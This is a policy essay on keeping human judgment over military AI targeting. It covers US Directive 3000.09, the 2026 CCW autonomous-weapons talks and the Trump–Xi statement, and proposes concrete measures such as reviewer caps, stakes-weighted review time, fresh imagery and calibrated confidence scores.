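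The two camps disagree most about weapons that attack people. A radar remains a military object until somebody dismantles it, but a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded immediately becomes unlawful to attack, and software would have to detect that change. The optimists' case for decision-support systems depends on commanders using the time they save for checking. In Gaza and Iran, commanders seem to have used it for more strikes instead.

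### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. A person can exercise this judgment at launch. The directive also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most weapons that choose their own targets go through senior review twice, before formal development and before fielding.

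The directive applies to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator, so the directive covers recognition software built into an armed drone. It mostly does not cover headquarters software that lists targets for many weapons, as Maven does, because that software is not itself a weapon. An image-recognition model could therefore undergo weapons testing for use in a single drone, yet be used without that testing to help a headquarters choose a thousand targets. The department's principles for responsible AI apply to both uses but are much less specific than the directive.

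The 2023 text is still in general circulation, despite President Trump's order to revise it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because officials, companies and lawyers disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. The department could not waive a law the way it can waive a directive, but authority over lethal force does not guarantee an officer the time to use it well.

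### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

Supporters of a treaty went into the November 2026 review conference with some momentum. An ICRC working paper had called the latest draft by the convention's expert group a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporting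 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though its count includes states that are merely open to negotiating.

Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings that week, and the last session ran past four on Saturday morning. Løvold's critical account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), traces how the wording changed through the final night. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

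The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing law covers the technology, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants new law said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

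The diplomat's verdict seems about right. Even with a mandate to "negotiate", the United States or Russia could have blocked the finished protocol. The weaker wording mainly reduces the pressure on them to agree to a protocol. States that want a treaty could write it outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need American or Russian consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. Amoroso and colleagues point out that some states have been withdrawing from the landmine treaty.

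The treaty talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a successful treaty would probably not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven, which are much of the problem.

### Two accounts of one meeting

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

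The official Chinese account is broader and less definite. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view of what both sides should do, without calling it an agreement or mentioning military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the understanding as covering "major" military decisions, which is narrower than Bessent's version, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

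The two accounts are compatible, and a shared principle may make later talks easier, but it would change little about how a targeting cell works. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote during the war with Iran that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", so his command would already meet Bessent's standard. The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza would also meet it, because each involved a person.

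### Control over software that only advises

Amoroso and colleagues propose a stricter test, extended meaningful human control. It builds on the ICRC's 2021 criteria for autonomous weapons, which require that people be able to judge whether a weapon will attack only lawful targets, and to intervene if necessary. For decision-support systems, the test would require that people be able to check whether the software represents the world accurately, form a considered judgment of its advice, foresee the effects of acting on it, and filter out errors. Under this test, approval by a reviewer who can do none of these things does not count as control.

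To make this possible, they ask for software designed around the limits of human attention, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in how the systems fail. They would prefer to write these requirements into a treaty, with national military manuals as the fallback.

The proposal is right to consider more than whether a person is present, but it contains no quantities. A defence ministry could copy the wording into its manual and still give each reviewer 200 targets a day, so practical measures have to specify the numbers.

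### Fewer files per reviewer

The simplest measure is a daily cap on the number of targets each reviewer checks. If a headquarters wants half an hour of checking per target and a reviewer can work carefully for six hours a day, the cap is 12 targets. Commanders who want to strike 300 targets a day then need 25 reviewers, and if they have only 10, they can strike at most 120. The cap prevents them from making up the difference with shorter reviews.

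Nobody seems to have tested such a cap on a targeting staff, but American medicine has a close precedent. In the 1980s, journalists found laboratories that paid technicians by the slide to look for cancer cells, and the technicians were missing cancers. Federal rules now limit a technician to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, and forbid laboratories to use that limit as a performance target. The same ban would suit any targeting staff whose superiors count targets, as Israeli superiors reportedly did.

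The longer check needs about 20 more reviewers than a five-minute check, which four or five people could do for the same 300 targets. That increase is far smaller than the nearly 2,000 posts that Maven is said to have made unnecessary in one targeting cell. But lawyers and experienced analysts are harder to find than clerks, and a force has to train them before a war.

### More minutes where a mistake would kill more people

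Reviewing every target for a fixed half hour wastes time on easy cases. Suppose a reviewer has 100 minutes for ten targets. Eight are desert radars, where a mistake would kill one civilian, and two are blocks of flats, where a mistake would kill twenty. One file in ten is wrong, and the chance of missing an error after t minutes of checking is e^(−t/10). Expected deaths are lowest when the reviewer spends about 30 minutes (10 × ln 20) longer on each block of flats than on each radar.

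| Division of 100 minutes | Per radar | Per block of flats | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.8 |
| Scaled to the stakes | 4 minutes | 34 minutes | 0.7 |

The reviewer works no longer than before, but expected deaths fall by more than 60 per cent. The size of the reduction depends on the assumed numbers, but expected deaths would still fall as long as each extra minute of review finds fewer errors than the last and the stakes differ between cases.

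Amoroso and colleagues similarly recommend that software slow people down at high-stakes decisions. For example, it could keep the "approve" button inactive for a set time. A reviewer can wait out a timer without reading anything, so it would be better to activate the button only after the reviewer has opened the latest image.

The main risk is sorting a target into the wrong group. The Minab school was in the database as part of a naval base, so a system that relied on the database would have given it the short review. The sorting therefore has to use facts from outside the disputed record, such as the age of the newest image or the distance to the nearest homes. Commanders who want to shorten a review because the target is about to move could also be required to write down what they expect the enemy to do in the meantime. This takes only a sentence and makes an invented deadline easier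 to spot later.

### A second source that could disagree

Two sources that repeat the same mistake can satisfy a rule that requires only "two sources". For buildings, a better rule is to require someone to look at a recent image before the strike. Suppose 1% of buildings change use each year. About 95 of 1,000 ten-year-old records will then list the wrong use, compared with at most about 10 if someone has confirmed every record within the past year.

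Minab is part of the case for this measure, because an image from 2018 already showed a playground there. If an analyst takes ten minutes to check a new image of one building, checking 1,000 buildings takes 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. The force also needs satellites or drones to take the images, and drones can do this more easily before the enemy starts shooting at them.

An image would have been less useful for checking the people on Lavender's list, because it can show that a building has become a school but not whether a man who lives in a flat belongs to a militant group. The second source for that might be an informant or an analyst who knows the family, and consulting either could take days. Under the presumption of civilian status, a reviewer who cannot find such a source should refuse the target.

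### Confidence scores and explanations

A commander can sensibly set a threshold for striking only if the software's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that judgments scored at 92 per cent are right about 92 times in 100. Engineers test this by comparing the scores with known answers. With 200 known cases, the measured rate will usually fall within four percentage points of the true rate, close enough to expose a badly overconfident system.

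Displaying a score is easy, but finding out which targets were real, so that the score can be checked, is much harder. In an exercise, the staff already know because they placed the decoys. In a war, someone has to investigate after each strike, and a force that skips damage assessment never learns whether its scores are still accurate.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not improve the final decision. In a 2020 experiment at IBM, people who saw a model's confidence knew better when to trust it, but the joint decisions were no more accurate, probably because the people knew nothing that the model did not. The score is therefore most useful for deciding which files to send to someone who has evidence the model lacks.

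In laboratory studies, the extra information in explanations did not make up for a shorter deadline and sometimes led people to check less. A paragraph explaining why a truck is probably a launcher also takes time to read. Reviewers would probably gain more from a short display of facts they can verify, such as the date and origin of each piece of evidence and whether two reports come from the same intercepted message. Amoroso and colleagues also warn against overwhelming users with irrelevant detail.

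Psychologists use the phrase "What You See Is All There Is" for people's habit of judging by the information in front of them and forgetting what is missing. A reviewer sees a list of targets, but the reason to reject one of them may be in another database. Software can counter this habit by showing what is missing, for instance that nobody has looked at a target building since 2018.

### Practice with the machine's mistakes

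Amoroso and colleagues want training to produce "reflective skepticism" rather than mere familiarity with procedures. Marketing leads users to overestimate what AI can do. Users may also accept advice selectively, when it confirms their stereotypes, so telling them in general terms to "be critical" may lead them to question the wrong recommendations.

Airports test baggage screeners with software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of ordinary luggage and tells the screener afterwards. A targeting staff could test its reviewers the same way, by inserting files with known faults. If one file in twenty is a test, a reviewer with 12 files a day would see about three tests a week and learn at once whether they caught each fault. A staff of 25 would complete about 75 tests a week, enough for a commander to notice if reviewers are missing half the faults rather than a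 tenth.

This would give reviewers the feedback they usually lack in war. It would take up 5 per cent of their time, and someone would have to make up plausible files. It also creates a danger that airports do not face, because a planted file that a reviewer wrongly approves could reach a weapon. The system would have to withdraw such files automatically. It would be safer to run the tests only in exercises.

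Training will not help much if reviewers suffer for using it. Amoroso and colleagues cite an asymmetry in blame. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the software is personally at fault, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Commanders can reduce this asymmetry by protecting reviewers who reject a target for a recorded reason. They can also record which officer set the length of the reviews, so that this officer shares responsibility for what the reviewers missed.

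### Limits set in advance

The ICRC lists limits on scale and situation of use, as well as the limits on area, time and type of target that suit a weapon without a link. A limit on scale is valuable because copies of a program share its faults. If 50 drones carry software that mistakes a certain milk tanker for a launcher, all 50 may attack milk tankers. If a person has to check the results and renew permission after every five strikes, the fault can cause at most five wrong strikes before someone has a chance to notice.

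Rules could confine a weapon to the open sea or to an area that civilians have left, or cap the number of engagements. These limits don't require a person to review an attack in its last seconds. But targets outside the permitted area escape, and a cap of five engagements would be disastrous for a battery facing 200 incoming drones. Air defence needs a higher cap, or none, along with a sector in which no friendly or civilian aircraft should be flying.

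### Using AI where mistakes cost less

A military that wants speed can seek it in tasks other than choosing targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes decision-support systems for two planning tasks. The first is supplying artillery with ammunition. Maven lets artillery find targets so quickly that the guns will soon run out of shells unless resupply speeds up too. Software could predict which unit will run short and suggest how to reach it.

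Their other case is the joint air tasking cycle, in which American staffs plan each day's flights 72 hours ahead. The planners match aircraft, crews and weapons to targets, then write the order assigning the flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could do this with fewer people and in much less time, which would let aircraft respond to events the planners did not foresee three days earlier.

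The main obstacle in both cases is access to data, much of which sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units. They therefore recommend making these data available first, then having soldiers and engineers develop software together, as the 18th Airborne Corps does, and trying the tools in real operations. They expect gains like those of the 20-person targeting cell, but the systems they describe do not exist yet.

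Ammunition supply is a good place to start using software because somebody can usually redirect a truck of shells sent to the wrong battery, though a battery without shells may be overrun in the meantime. The air tasking cycle overlaps with targeting, since two of its stages are developing targets and choosing weapons for them, but it gives commanders a clear choice. If software saves 24 of the cycle's 72 hours, they can shorten the cycle to two days, or keep it at three and spend the extra day looking at new images of every building on the target list.

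### Do added checks lose battles?

An extra check can prevent wrong strikes, but it can also let real targets escape. Suppose software identifies 30 vehicles a day as mobile launchers, 8 per cent of them wrongly, and each vehicle stays in place for 40 minutes on average. An extra five-minute check lets about 12 per cent of the vehicles drive off, including about three real launchers. If the check also prevents 1.5 wrong strikes a day, it is worth making only if the commander considers hitting a civilian truck more than about twice as bad as letting a launcher go. Many commanders would, but one who expects each surviving launcher to hit a crowded city that evening might reasonably decide otherwise.

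The objection is much weaker for buildings, which don't move. If the same force also strikes 270 buildings a day, an extra five minutes on each takes 22.5 hours of work, or about four more reviewers. The check also saves weapons. If one building in twenty is the wrong target, the force wastes more than 13 bombs or missiles a day on targets with no military value.

A force can also do much of the checking before the fighting starts, when it costs no opportunities at all.

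| Target | Before the fight | When the target appears |
|---|---|---|
| Building on a prepared list | New image, second source, legal review | Look for changes since the last image |
| Mobile launcher | Test the software on decoys, agree on criteria and areas | Look at the live picture, rule out a decoy |
| Incoming missile | Test the system, set its sector, publish safe air routes | Watch, and stop it if something looks wrong |

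An attacker that chooses when to start a war has the least excuse for not doing the work in the middle column. A defender under surprise attack may not have time for it, but can do it in peacetime for the targets it expects to need.

Information prepared before a strike can be out of date by the time the strike happens. An image taken on Monday, for example, will not show families who took shelter in the building on Wednesday. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel a strike when such a fact becomes apparent, so someone with the authority to stop the strike still has to check the target shortly before the weapon arrives. Preparation shortens this check because the reviewer only has to look for what has changed.
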